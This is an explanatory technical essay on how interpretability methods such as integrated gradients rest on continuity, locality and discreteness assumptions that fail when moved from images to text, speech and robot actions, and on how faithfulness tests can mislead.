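# Input assumptions that fail when alignment and interpretability techniques move between text, images, audio and actions

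## What do these tools assume about their input?

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model arrives at its output, and alignment research tries to make that output match what people intend. Researchers in both fields built most of their tools for a single modality, or kind of data that a model takes in or produces. They worked largely with photographs when they developed gradient attribution, which scores parts of an input by the derivative of the model's output, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few learned directions, reached their present form in work on text, as did reward models, which score outputs the way people would, and the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

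Many current models handle several modalities at once. One network may take a typed question, a photograph and a recording, and another may control a robot arm. Researchers therefore apply existing tools to new kinds of data. Whether a tool still works depends on whether the new data has the properties that the tool's inventors could take for granted in the original data.

### Four input spaces

An input space is the set of all inputs a model can receive, together with a rule for what counts as a small change to one of them. The modalities differ most in this rule, which people tend to forget.

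A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for model inputs, contains 150,528 numbers. The values are discrete, but researchers treat them as continuous because the steps are so small that brightening every pixel by one step makes no visible difference. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues point out in *FAST* (2025), a paper on robot actions, that JPEG compression works so well because pixels often vary smoothly.

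Text reaches a model as a sequence of integers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into words and pieces of words and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models have a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Entries 5,000 and 5,001 need not have anything in common, and no entry lies between them. The smallest possible edit swaps, adds or deletes one entry, and a reader can usually see it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey of how language models cope with altered inputs, point out that an attacker can change a picture imperceptibly but generally has to settle for visible changes to text that keep its meaning. Keeping the meaning is hard to guarantee, because an edit meant to be harmless can change the right answer.

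A sound recording is a list of pressure readings. Speech models commonly take 16,000 of them a second, so ten seconds of speech is 160,000 numbers, slightly more than the photograph above. A single reading means nothing by itself, and one vowel can span a thousand or more. The readings vary almost continuously, as pixels do, but they also swing between positive and negative hundreds of times a second. Delaying a recording by a few thousandths of a second changes nearly every number in it, but a listener hears the same words.

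Robot actions are probably the least familiar of the four. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. The VLA in *OpenVLA* (2024) outputs seven numbers at each step to steer one arm and its gripper. The one in *π0* (2024) outputs a "chunk" of 50 future actions at a time. Each action is a vector of 18 numbers, enough for two arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso that moves up and down.

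These numbers are continuous, but some designs divide them into bins. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each of its seven numbers into 256 equal bins, so an action becomes seven integers. π0 keeps the values continuous. It starts from random noise and moves the whole chunk towards a plausible movement in ten small steps. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) associates binning with early VLAs and continuous generators with more recent ones. But the model in *π\*0.6* (2025), which issues joint angles and gripper commands 50 times a second, is trained on both discrete and continuous actions.

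### From raw data to the residual stream

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can process all four kinds of data as sequences of vectors. Each unit of a sequence is a token, which can come from a piece of a word, an image patch, a stretch of audio or part of an action. A token's embedding is the vector that represents it inside the model.

A text model converts each token to an embedding by looking it up in a table. The table has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry, and token number 5,000 gets row 5,000, so there can't be more distinct text embeddings than rows.

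Images have no such table. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, lists each patch's pixel values and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get an embedding. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-by-224 image gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The model then adds a learned vector to each embedding to mark the patch's position.

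The same method works for sound. Gemma 4 12B, one of the models in Google DeepMind's report, maps image patches of 48 by 48 pixels and 40-millisecond stretches of audio directly into its embedding space by matrix multiplication. Each patch starts as 6,912 numbers and each stretch of audio as 640, and both become vectors of 3,840 numbers. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that length for the model's whole input space, including words.

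Most vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, use a longer route. A separately trained vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, first turns the image into a list of vectors. A projector, which can be as small as a single matrix, then maps each of these to the length that the language model expects. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the combined input as

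$$[\,p_1, \dots, p_n,\ e_1, \dots, e_m\,]$$

where the $e$'s are word embeddings and the $p$'s are the projected image vectors, or visual tokens. In the training they describe, the loss covers only the words of the caption: the model has to predict them correctly from what comes before. No term in that loss pulls a visual token towards a row of the word table, and it would land exactly on one only by accident. The language model therefore receives vectors that no text could have produced.

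Once inside the transformer, each position has a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Positions exchange information in the attention layers. Each such layer contains several attention heads, and a head adds to position $i$ the vector

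$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. In a typical language model the sum runs over position $i$ and the positions before it. In a vision transformer it runs over the whole image. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix to get a score for every vocabulary entry, and those scores determine the next word.

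### The three assumptions

The continuity assumption is that points between two valid inputs are themselves meaningful inputs. Gradient methods rest on it through the approximation

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

which predicts how the output $f$ changes when the input $x$ moves by a small step $\delta$. The prediction concerns real data only if real data lies where the step leads. Raise one pixel from 120 to 121 and the result is still a photograph, so here the assumption holds. Move the embedding of "cat" a tenth of the way towards "dog" and the result is a perfectly good vector that appears in no sentence.

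Even when inputs are continuous numbers, a point between two valid inputs may not be valid. One good plan for a robot arm may pass a vase on the left and another may pass it on the right, but their average hits the vase. Similarly, the average of two unrelated photographs is a double exposure. The assumption that intermediate points are valid is safest for small steps and gets weaker over longer paths, even in the modality where it looks most natural.

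The locality assumption is that a unit of the input, or the activation at its position, carries the information about that place, and that other units or activations don't carry it as well. A researcher who deletes one image token to test whether the model needs the object there relies on both claims.

In Gemma 4 12B, locality holds for audio before the first layer. According to *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), token $i$ corresponds to samples $640i$ up to $640(i+1)$, so its initial embedding depends only on those 40 milliseconds. After one attention layer this may no longer be true, because attention adds a weighted share of other positions to $h_i$. Elhage and colleagues prefer the term "residual stream" to "embedding" partly because they believe that some of the vector at one token is often reserved for information about other tokens.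 They were writing about text models, so locality is already imperfect in text.

In a typical VLM the problem starts earlier, because the vision encoder has mixed information between patches many times before the language model receives its first visual token. Older convolutional image networks had locality built into every layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the vision transformer makes little use of the image's two-dimensional layout beyond cutting it into patches, and has to learn all other spatial relations from data. A tool designed for convolutional networks could therefore rely on a kind of locality that vision transformers do not provide.

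The discreteness assumption is that inputs or outputs come from a finite vocabulary whose items can be listed, named and swapped. Text satisfies this assumption. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review produces another film review, and anyone can describe the change. Visual tokens from a projector can't be listed, named or swapped in this way, since there is no list to choose a replacement from.

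Some models fall in between, such as *Apertus 1.5*, a pair of open Swiss models (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). They turn each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 131,072 image codes and each fortieth of a second of sound into one of 4,096 audio codes. These codes come after the words in a single vocabulary. A researcher can list the codes and swap one for another, but naming them is harder. In *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024) compared earlier image codes with words and concluded that such codes mostly stand for parts of objects and lack a cohesive grammar.

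Action bins are discrete in an even weaker sense, because they are ordered. Bin 130 lies between bins 129 and 131, and a robot that picks the wrong neighbour makes only a small error. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier VLAs represented the bins with arbitrary text tokens, which lack this order. Its own robot model gives neighbouring bins similar symbols. When a robot issues commands at a high rate, each action token can also be almost the same as the one before. Pertsch and colleagues explain that a model can then score well in training by copying the last token. Text is rarely this repetitive. A tool that treats action bins as words will run, but it ignores both the order of the bins and the repetition.

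### Why a broken assumption stays hidden

None of these mismatches produces an error message. Software checks that an array has the right shape, and in Gemma 4 12B a word, an image patch and a stretch of audio each arrive as 3,840 numbers. Code written for words therefore also runs on image patches and audio, and returns a result in the usual format.

The logit lens reads an intermediate activation by passing it through the model's output layer to get a ranking of words. The calculation is a matrix multiplication followed by a sort, so it produces a top five for any vector, even random noise. Similarly, the gradient with respect to a word embedding exists whether or not any word lies in the direction it points. The robot policy OpenVLA represents its 256 action bins by overwriting the 256 least-used entries in its language model's vocabulary. A tool that still looked up the original strings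 would print a rare piece of text where the model had predicted a motor command.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, describe a similar trait in programs that map high-dimensional data. These programs assume that the data lie on a smooth surface, called a manifold. When the data do not, the programs find some smooth structure anyway rather than "error out". Robinson and colleagues focus on the word table, which is a finite set of points, yet researchers commonly reason as if a language model acted on all the space around them.

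A footnote in π0 explains that "token" there means any slot in the sequence, whether it holds something discrete, such as a piece of a word, or something continuous, such as a robot action. This usage is practical and now common, but it means that a description of an experiment on tokens can read the same for words and motor commands, even though only the words come from a fixed vocabulary.

### When a failure is a transfer failure

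A tool that does badly on a new modality may have done just as badly on the old one. Attributing the failure to the change of modality requires evidence that the tool did better in its original setting on a comparable test. The two tests should at least use the same question, score answers in a similar way and allow for guessing.

The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose a tool has to point to the part of an input that decided the model's answer. It succeeds on 60% of photographs, each cut into ten regions, and on 60% of recordings, each cut into two halves. The scores are equal, but guessing would give 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. One reasonable correction is

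$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

where $s$ is the tool's score and $b$ is the score from guessing. It gives about 0.56 for the photographs and 0.20 for the recordings.

In this invented case the tool works less well on recordings than on photographs, but it still finds something. It would have failed completely if it did no better than guessing, or than a simple substitute such as always marking the middle of the image. Partial and complete failure call for different responses, since a weakened tool may still be worth repairing or combining with others.

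Sometimes a technique only appears to fail because the measurement is wrong. A sample-by-sample distance would make the slightly delayed recording look badly damaged, although it sounds the same. The choice of reference point can also mislead. Krojer and colleagues object to judging visual tokens by their similarity to single vocabulary entries. They argue that the natural comparison is with the vectors that words in a sentence have partway through the network. If a visual token looks meaningless against the vocabulary but meaningful against words in context, the first result reflects a poor choice of reference rather than a real failure.

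Someone testing a method on speech has little reason to repeat the whole test on photographs, so the comparison with the original modality is often missing. Without it, we can conclude only that the tool fails on speech, for reasons still unknown. Even a side-by-side test can leave the cause unclear, because a language model and a robot policy differ in size, training data and task as well as in modality, and any of these could explain a gap between them.

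## Does gradient attribution work when the input is words?

Suppose a classifier outputs the probability that a film review is positive. Gradient attribution scores each word in the review using the derivative of that probability with respect to the word's embedding. It therefore relies on the continuity assumption, that a slightly changed input is still a valid input. This holds for pixels, but a slightly changed word embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word.

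### From a slope to a path

The gradient of an output $F$ with respect to one input number $x_i$ is $\partial F/\partial x_i$. Researchers often multiply it by $x_i$, because in a linear model a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. A word's embedding holds hundreds of numbers, so with text they also have to combine hundreds of results into one score per word. They can add up the products of gradient and input or take the length (the norm) of the gradient vector. The norm shows how strongly the output depends on a word, but not whether the word raises or lowers it.

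Plain gradients give misleading attributions where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though it alone caused the output to change.

Their remedy is Integrated Gradients (IG). The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and draws a straight line from it to the real input $x$. IG averages the gradient along that line and multiplies the average by the distance that each coordinate travelled:

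$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives $x$ the correct score of 1. For a real network, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though their translation model needed up to 1,000.

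IG also has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in output:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for any smooth path from $x'$ to $x$, even one that passes through meaningless inputs. It therefore doesn't show that the path makes sense.

With a photograph and a black baseline, the path makes reasonable sense. Each pixel at point $\alpha$ has $\alpha$ times its final value, so the path shows the same photograph getting brighter, and the darker versions resemble pictures a camera could take. With text, the line from the zero vector to the embedding of "good" passes through shorter versions of that embedding, none of which is in the word table. All the words of the sentence are scaled together, so halfway along the path the model receives a whole sentence of such vectors.

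Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid text input. They defend using it as the starting point by arguing that unimportant words tend to end training with short embeddings, which makes zero the limit of unimportance. This argument doesn't cover the points between zero and the actual input.

### Two models that agree on every text

A small example shows what those points can do. Suppose a text has two possible words, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Compare the models

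$$f = x_1 x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g = x_1^3 x_2$$

Both models output 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so nobody could tell them apart by giving them any of the four possible texts.

Now apply IG from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. On the straight line both coordinates equal $\alpha$. For $f$, the derivative with respect to either word is $\alpha$, so each word scores

$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

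For $g$, the derivatives are $3x_1^2x_2 = 3\alpha^3$ and $x_1^3 = \alpha^3$, which gives

$$\int_0^1 3\alpha^3\,d\alpha = \tfrac34 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 \alpha^3\,d\alpha = \tfrac14$$

The two words get equal scores in $f$, but in $g$ the first word's score is three times the second's. Completeness holds for both functions. The scores differ only because $f$ and $g$ differ at points that are not texts, such as $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where $f$ is 1/4 and $g$ is 1/16. Replacing the cube with a higher power $n$ gives scores of $n/(n+1)$ and $1/(n+1)$, so the first word can get nearly all the attribution while the model's behaviour on text stays the same. Plain gradients have the same problem, since at $(1,1)$ they are $(1,1)$ for $f$ and $(3,1)$ for $g$.

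Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal attribution scores, and integrated gradients (IG) meets this requirement. But "all inputs" here means all vectors, while someone explaining a text model cares about all texts, which are a far smaller set. Ordinary training on text never shows the model anything outside that set, though adversarial training on perturbed embeddings does. Without such training, the network's outputs for vectors between word embeddings are a by-product of how it fits the words.

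If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were the brightness of two pixels, the different scores would reflect a real difference in behaviour. A half-bright pixel is a valid input, so a test on grey images would distinguish $f$ from $g$.

### What should stand for a missing word?

A black image is an obvious baseline for photographs, but text has no obvious counterpart. Researchers have tried the zero vector, the embedding of the padding token that fills up short inputs, the embedding of the mask token, and the average of all embeddings. Only models trained to fill in hidden words, such as BERT (2018), have a mask token.

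Enguehard (2023) argues in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* for using the mask token as the baseline. Enguehard's reason is that training doesn't change the padding embedding, so it could happen to lie close to a particular word, whereas the mask embedding is trained to stand in for any word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) add in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* that a baseline should produce an output near zero. In their test, an input of 100 mask tokens gave an output of 0.07, and 100 padding tokens gave 1.12.

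These researchers rely heavily on a measure called comprehensiveness to compare explanations. They remove or mask the 20% of words with the highest scores and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. They treat a larger fall as a sign of a better explanation. On SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, Enguehard raised IG's comprehensiveness on BERT from 0.235 to 0.345 by changing only the baseline, from the padding token to the mask token.

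A more recent comparison got the opposite result. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tried all four baselines on a relative of BERT that rates how goal-directed a text is. The mask did worst, by a small but consistent margin, and they chose the zero vector. The best baseline seems to depend on the model and the task. This is awkward because a user has to choose one before knowing what a correct explanation looks like.

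### Paths that stay closer to real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, kept the padding baseline and changed the path. Their method starts from the word being scored and picks an "anchor" from that word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. One version picks the neighbour that needs the least adjustment in the next step, and another picks the one with the most coordinates already between the word and the baseline.

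The next step makes the path monotone, so that no coordinate ever turns back. Where a coordinate of the anchor lies outside the range between the current word $w$ and the baseline $w'$, the method replaces it with

$$w_j - \tfrac{1}{m}(w_j - w'_j)$$

where $m$ is the number of points on the path. The adjusted vector becomes a point on the path, and the search starts again from the anchor.

This adjustment moves the point off the real word that the search found. Sanyal and Ren measured the average distance from path points to the nearest word. On SST2 with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the new path reduced this distance from 0.344 to about 0.23, so its points are closer to real words but still miss them. A continuous path can't consist only of words, because words are isolated points. Sanyal and Ren insert midpoints between neighbouring points to make the scores add up more exactly,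 but a midpoint between two words isn't a word either. Enguehard also points out that the mathematics doesn't require a monotone path.

Sanyal and Ren tested their method with three models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on three sets of film reviews and report better results than IG and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. On SST2 with DistilBERT, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310. The careful search for anchors explains only part of the improvement. When they picked anchors at random from the entire vocabulary, they still got about 90% of the improvement in log-odds (a related measure that uses the logarithm of the probability) with DistilBERT on the IMDB reviews.

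Sinha Roy and Kundu worried that such a path could stray too far from the straight line. Their Uniform Discretized IG places evenly spaced points on that line, finds an anchor near each, and then applies the same monotone step. With DistilBERT on SST2, its comprehensiveness was 0.389, compared with 0.301 for Discretized IG and 0.248 for IG. Its lead over IG was smaller when BERT was used to find answers in short passages, where it scored 0.742 and IG scored 0.732.

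However, they also changed the baseline from padding to mask. Their SST2 figures for IG match, to the third decimal, those that Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. Enguehard's ordinary IG with a mask baseline scored 0.445 on the same dataset with DistilBERT, which is higher than the new method. The two experiments may differ in detail, but the new path may well have given no improvement beyond that from the new baseline.

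Sequential IG, the method that Enguehard proposes, moves one word at a time. To score word $i$ it leaves every other word in place and draws the line from the mask embedding to that word. Completeness then applies to each word separately. Before a final rescaling, the score of word $i$ is

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

Both terms are outputs on sequences of real tokens, so whatever the model does between those sequences cancels out. Sequential IG gives both words a score of 1 in $f$ and in $g$, so it passes the test that IG fails. Because of the cancellation, one extra run of the model per word could also replace the integral.

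However, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. In the example, they total 2, but the output changes by only 1. Redundant words cause the opposite problem. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible" and either one is enough for a negative verdict, masking just one doesn't change the output, so both score zero. IG can split the credit between them.

Enguehard's comprehensiveness results on SST2 help to separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline:

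| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Discretized IG | padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Sequential IG | padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| IG | mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized IG | mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential IG | mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

Changing the baseline improves IG's scores roughly two to eight times as much as discretizing the path does. With the mask as the baseline, the discretized path scores lower than the straight one. Enguehard takes this as a sign that the discreteness of words matters less than Sanyal and Ren thought. Three closely related models are limited evidence for that, and the method with the best scores is the only one that doesn't depend on points between words.

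### Do the tests themselves use unnatural text?

All of these gains were measured with comprehensiveness and similar metrics, which alter the text. SST2 contains the sentence "a remarkable 179-minute meditation on the nature of revolution". IG and Sequential IG both rank "remarkable" and "meditation" near the top, and removing them leaves "a 179-minute on the nature of revolution". If the model's confidence drops, the two words may have mattered to its prediction, or the broken sentence may have caused the drop.

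*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of certain alterations to the input and the model was trained on inputs with those alterations. Masking a word roughly meets the second requirement for BERT, which was trained on masked text. Deleting words or setting their embeddings to zero generally does not.

A measure can also favour methods that resemble it. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?*, compared six methods under three measures, and each tended to do best under the measure that matched its own definition. IG did well when they erased words by setting embeddings to zero, which is the change that IG with a zero baseline approximates. By the same logic, any measure that masks words should favour Sequential IG. When Aghababaei and colleagues ran Sequential IG with a zero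 baseline and removed words instead of masking them, it took ten times as long as IG and did no better, except in comprehensiveness on texts of up to ten tokens.

### A test with a known answer

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got around this by creating data in which they knew which tokens determined the label. They inserted invented tokens at random places in copies of real texts and labeled the copies according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token means "negative" and another means "positive". In harder versions, a token affects the label only if a certain other token is present, or the label depends on the order of two tokens. They then trained a model on the real and altered texts together.

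Two checks confirm that the model uses the shortcut. On new texts with planted tokens it scores close to 100%, and a model that has seen only the original data scores 50%, which is chance. A faithful method must therefore rank the planted tokens first. Bastings and colleagues report precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that are planted ones. They compared BERT with an LSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word. On SST2 the precision was:

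| Network | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | IG, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | IG, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The comparison covered three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. On BERT, the plain gradient norm matched or beat integrated gradients (IG) in all nine combinations, while on the LSTM, IG did better in eight and tied in one. IG's precision on BERT depended heavily on the baseline. On IMDB reviews with one planted token, it was 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with the zero vector and 0.28 with the padding token. Even the weak results are better than guessing, since a typical SST2 sentence has about 20 tokens and a random pick would find a single planted one about 5% of the time.

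Both networks read the same words from a finite vocabulary, so discreteness alone can't explain why IG does badly on BERT and well on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward, make its gradients less noisy. That would explain why the plain gradient norm succeeds, but not why IG does badly.

### Faults that images already had

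Some of IG's problems already arise with images. IG multiplies each score by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero, even if it belongs to a black cat that the model has recognised. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrated this on a standard image classifier. Text suffers less from this problem because an ordinary word's embedding hardly ever equals the baseline. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained models and that a good baseline may not exist.

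Completeness itself also limits what attribution scores can show. Suppose the output depends on the brightness of one pixel as $F(x) = x(1-x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output is 0 at both ends, so by completeness the pixel must score zero. Yet dimming it slightly would raise the output, and at half brightness the output would be 1/4. Every point on this path is a valid shade of grey, so the continuity assumption holds, but a score of zero still doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant.

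The usual requirements also don't always determine how to share credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. IG gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features on one after another and averages over all orders, gives each feature half. The researchers call a preference for one answer "somewhat subjective".

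Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, two older tools for images, fail a more basic check. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that both can give a score of zero to the only feature that changed the output. They also noted that testing attributions by randomly changing pixels can produce a picture unlike anything in training. Text adds another problem, because none of the points between the two ends of the path are valid inputs. Two models that behave identically on every real input can therefore get different scores.

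### Tests on models that write

The experiments described above from 2024 or earlier used small models that read a text and output a label or pick out an answer. A generative model such as Llama predicts one token at a time, and each prediction needs its own set of attribution scores.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) test attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They randomly keep or erase each word, with a probability based on its attribution score, and measure how much the model's prediction changes. An earlier version of this test favored methods that gave high scores overall, because those methods kept more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words, while integrated gradients (IG) kept about 18. Huang and Chan therefore raise all of a method's scores to one power, chosen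 so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

With this correction, IG performs much like simpler gradient methods. When the test keeps the high-scoring words, IG averages 0.504 on one model and 0.458 on the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. When the test removes those words, IG beats random scores on one model (0.864 to 0.779) and matches them on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remain. As Huang and Chan acknowledge, the test still erases a word by setting its embedding to zero. The earlier finding on matching measures suggests that this should help IG, if anything.

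*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result for IG, but the evidence is weak. The test puts a passage from a story in front of a science passage that contains the answer to a question, and compares the credit each receives. IG scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four generative models, which suggests that it favoured the irrelevant story. However, the score compares only a few marked words in the science passage with the entire story, so it could be negative even if every word received equal credit. The paper also reports scores of up to 5.10 for its own method, though the measure as defined can't exceed 1 for that method.

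Part of the difficulty may come from how models generate text rather than from the input being words. When a model reasons in several steps, a word in the question can affect the answer through text the model has already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) combined existing attribution scores into a graph and compared this with the ordinary way of using the scores, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. The graph did better in all 40 tests on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average. Those tests also alter the input, but the graph improved the results without changing how the underlying methods handle words.

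IG has a clearer advantage when researchers score parts of a language model rather than parts of its input. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which ranks components such as attention heads, IG scores 1.20 on an addition task, gradient times input scores 0.14, and a newer method that learns its rankings scores 1.89. An attention head's output isn't limited to a finite list of vectors, as a word's embedding is, so a path between two outputs doesn't leave a list of valid points. It can still pass through states that the model never reaches on real text.

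## Why does attribution become unreliable on speech and time series?

Attribution often fails on speech and on other measurements taken over time, such as a patient's blood pressure, even though sound avoids the problem that integrated gradients (IG) has with words. With silence as the baseline, the path to a recording consists of the same recording at lower volumes, all of which are valid inputs. The continuity assumption therefore holds about as well as it does for a photograph that gradually gets brighter.

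Speech has no ready-made unit of explanation. At 16,000 readings a second, three seconds of speech produce 48,000 scores for about ten words, and nobody can listen to a single reading and judge whether its score is right. With text, the tokenizer has already split the input into pieces that a reader can recognise. A photograph has even more numbers than the speech clip, but people can see objects in it when they look at a heat map laid over it.

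### Nine versions of one speech model

*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attribution gives the same result when repeated. The paper calls this reliability and distinguishes it from validity, which is whether the highlighted parts determined the output.

The researchers fine-tuned wav2vec2, a pretrained speech transformer, nine times for each task, changing only the random seed. The seed fixes chance elements of training, such as the starting weights of the new classifier. Two of the tasks, identifying the speaker's gender and telling 40 speakers apart, used 12,040 recordings. The third was to identify the intent of a spoken command, with the intent split into an action, an object and a location.

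The nine versions gave nearly identical answers, with an average accuracy of at least 99% on every task and a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.98 on the full test sets, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. On the few recordings that at least one version got wrong, kappa was lower, between 0.36 and 0.68.

Shen and colleagues assumed that such similar models rely on similar parts of a recording, so a reliable method should highlight similar parts. Their measure, inter-seed agreement (ISA), compares versions $i$ and $j$ over $N$ recordings:

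$$\mathrm{ISA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|T_i(n)\cap T_j(n)|}{|T_i(n)|}$$

Here $T_i(n)$ is the set of positions in recording $n$ that get the top 20% of scores from version $i$. Nine versions form 36 pairs. If scores were random, a position in one version's top 20% would have a 20% chance of being in another's, so chance agreement is about 0.2. Shen and colleagues estimated chance agreement by shuffling the scores, which also works for cases such as a four-word command, where 20% is less than one word.

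The study tested four attribution methods. Two use gradients: plain gradients and integrated gradients (IG). The other two, feature ablation and LIME, remove parts of the input. Feature ablation silences one piece at a time and records the change in output. LIME silences many random combinations of pieces, fits a linear model to the results, and uses its coefficients as the attribution scores. On the raw waveform, the pieces were 10 milliseconds long because shorter ones would have required too much computation.

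Shen and colleagues also scored three representations of the input: the waveform, a spectrogram (which shows how strong each frequency is over time) and the CNN embeddings. These embeddings are vectors that wav2vec2's convolutional layers pass to its transformer every 20 milliseconds. The convolutional layers were kept fixed, so all nine versions of the model received the same embeddings.

Most median agreements were below 0.6. Integrated gradients (IG) was generally the most reliable method, but it scored 0.5 or lower on most tasks. A score of 0.5 drops to 0.375 after correcting for guessing. The best result was about 0.7, for IG on the gender task with CNN embeddings, but it varied widely between pairs. LIME was usually barely better than shuffled scores.

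### Averaging scores or silencing whole words

Shen and colleagues tried averaging the scores within each word, which they located with a forced aligner, a program that matches a transcript to a recording. The answer in the intent tasks depends on specific words, so averaging should have helped there, but agreement still never rose above 0.6.

Feature ablation and LIME did much better on the intent tasks when they silenced whole words from the start, although results improved less on the location task than on the other two. On the gender and speaker tasks, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable.

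Shen and colleagues suspect that neighbouring pieces of sound carry much the same information, so the effect of each one is small and noisy. Averaging their scores can't fix this. Suppose a model can recognise the word "lights" from any one of the word's 30 slices of 10 milliseconds. Silencing one slice changes nothing because 29 remain, so all 30 scores and their average are zero, even though silencing the whole word changes the answer. In text this problem requires two redundant words, but in speech it can occur within a single word.

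Researchers still average fine-grained scores. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a paper on detecting fake voices, uses Grad-CAM, a gradient method developed for image networks, and averages the scores over phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. Shen and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor phonemes, so their result doesn't refute this approach, but it is a good reason to repeat the analysis with several seeds.

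### Do equally accurate models use the same cues?

The assumption behind ISA may be wrong. A speaker's voice is audible throughout a recording, so one version of the model might identify it from the first second and another from the last. Perfect explanations of the two would then have zero agreement. A method that marked the first fifth of every recording would have an agreement of 1 without explaining how either version identifies the speaker.

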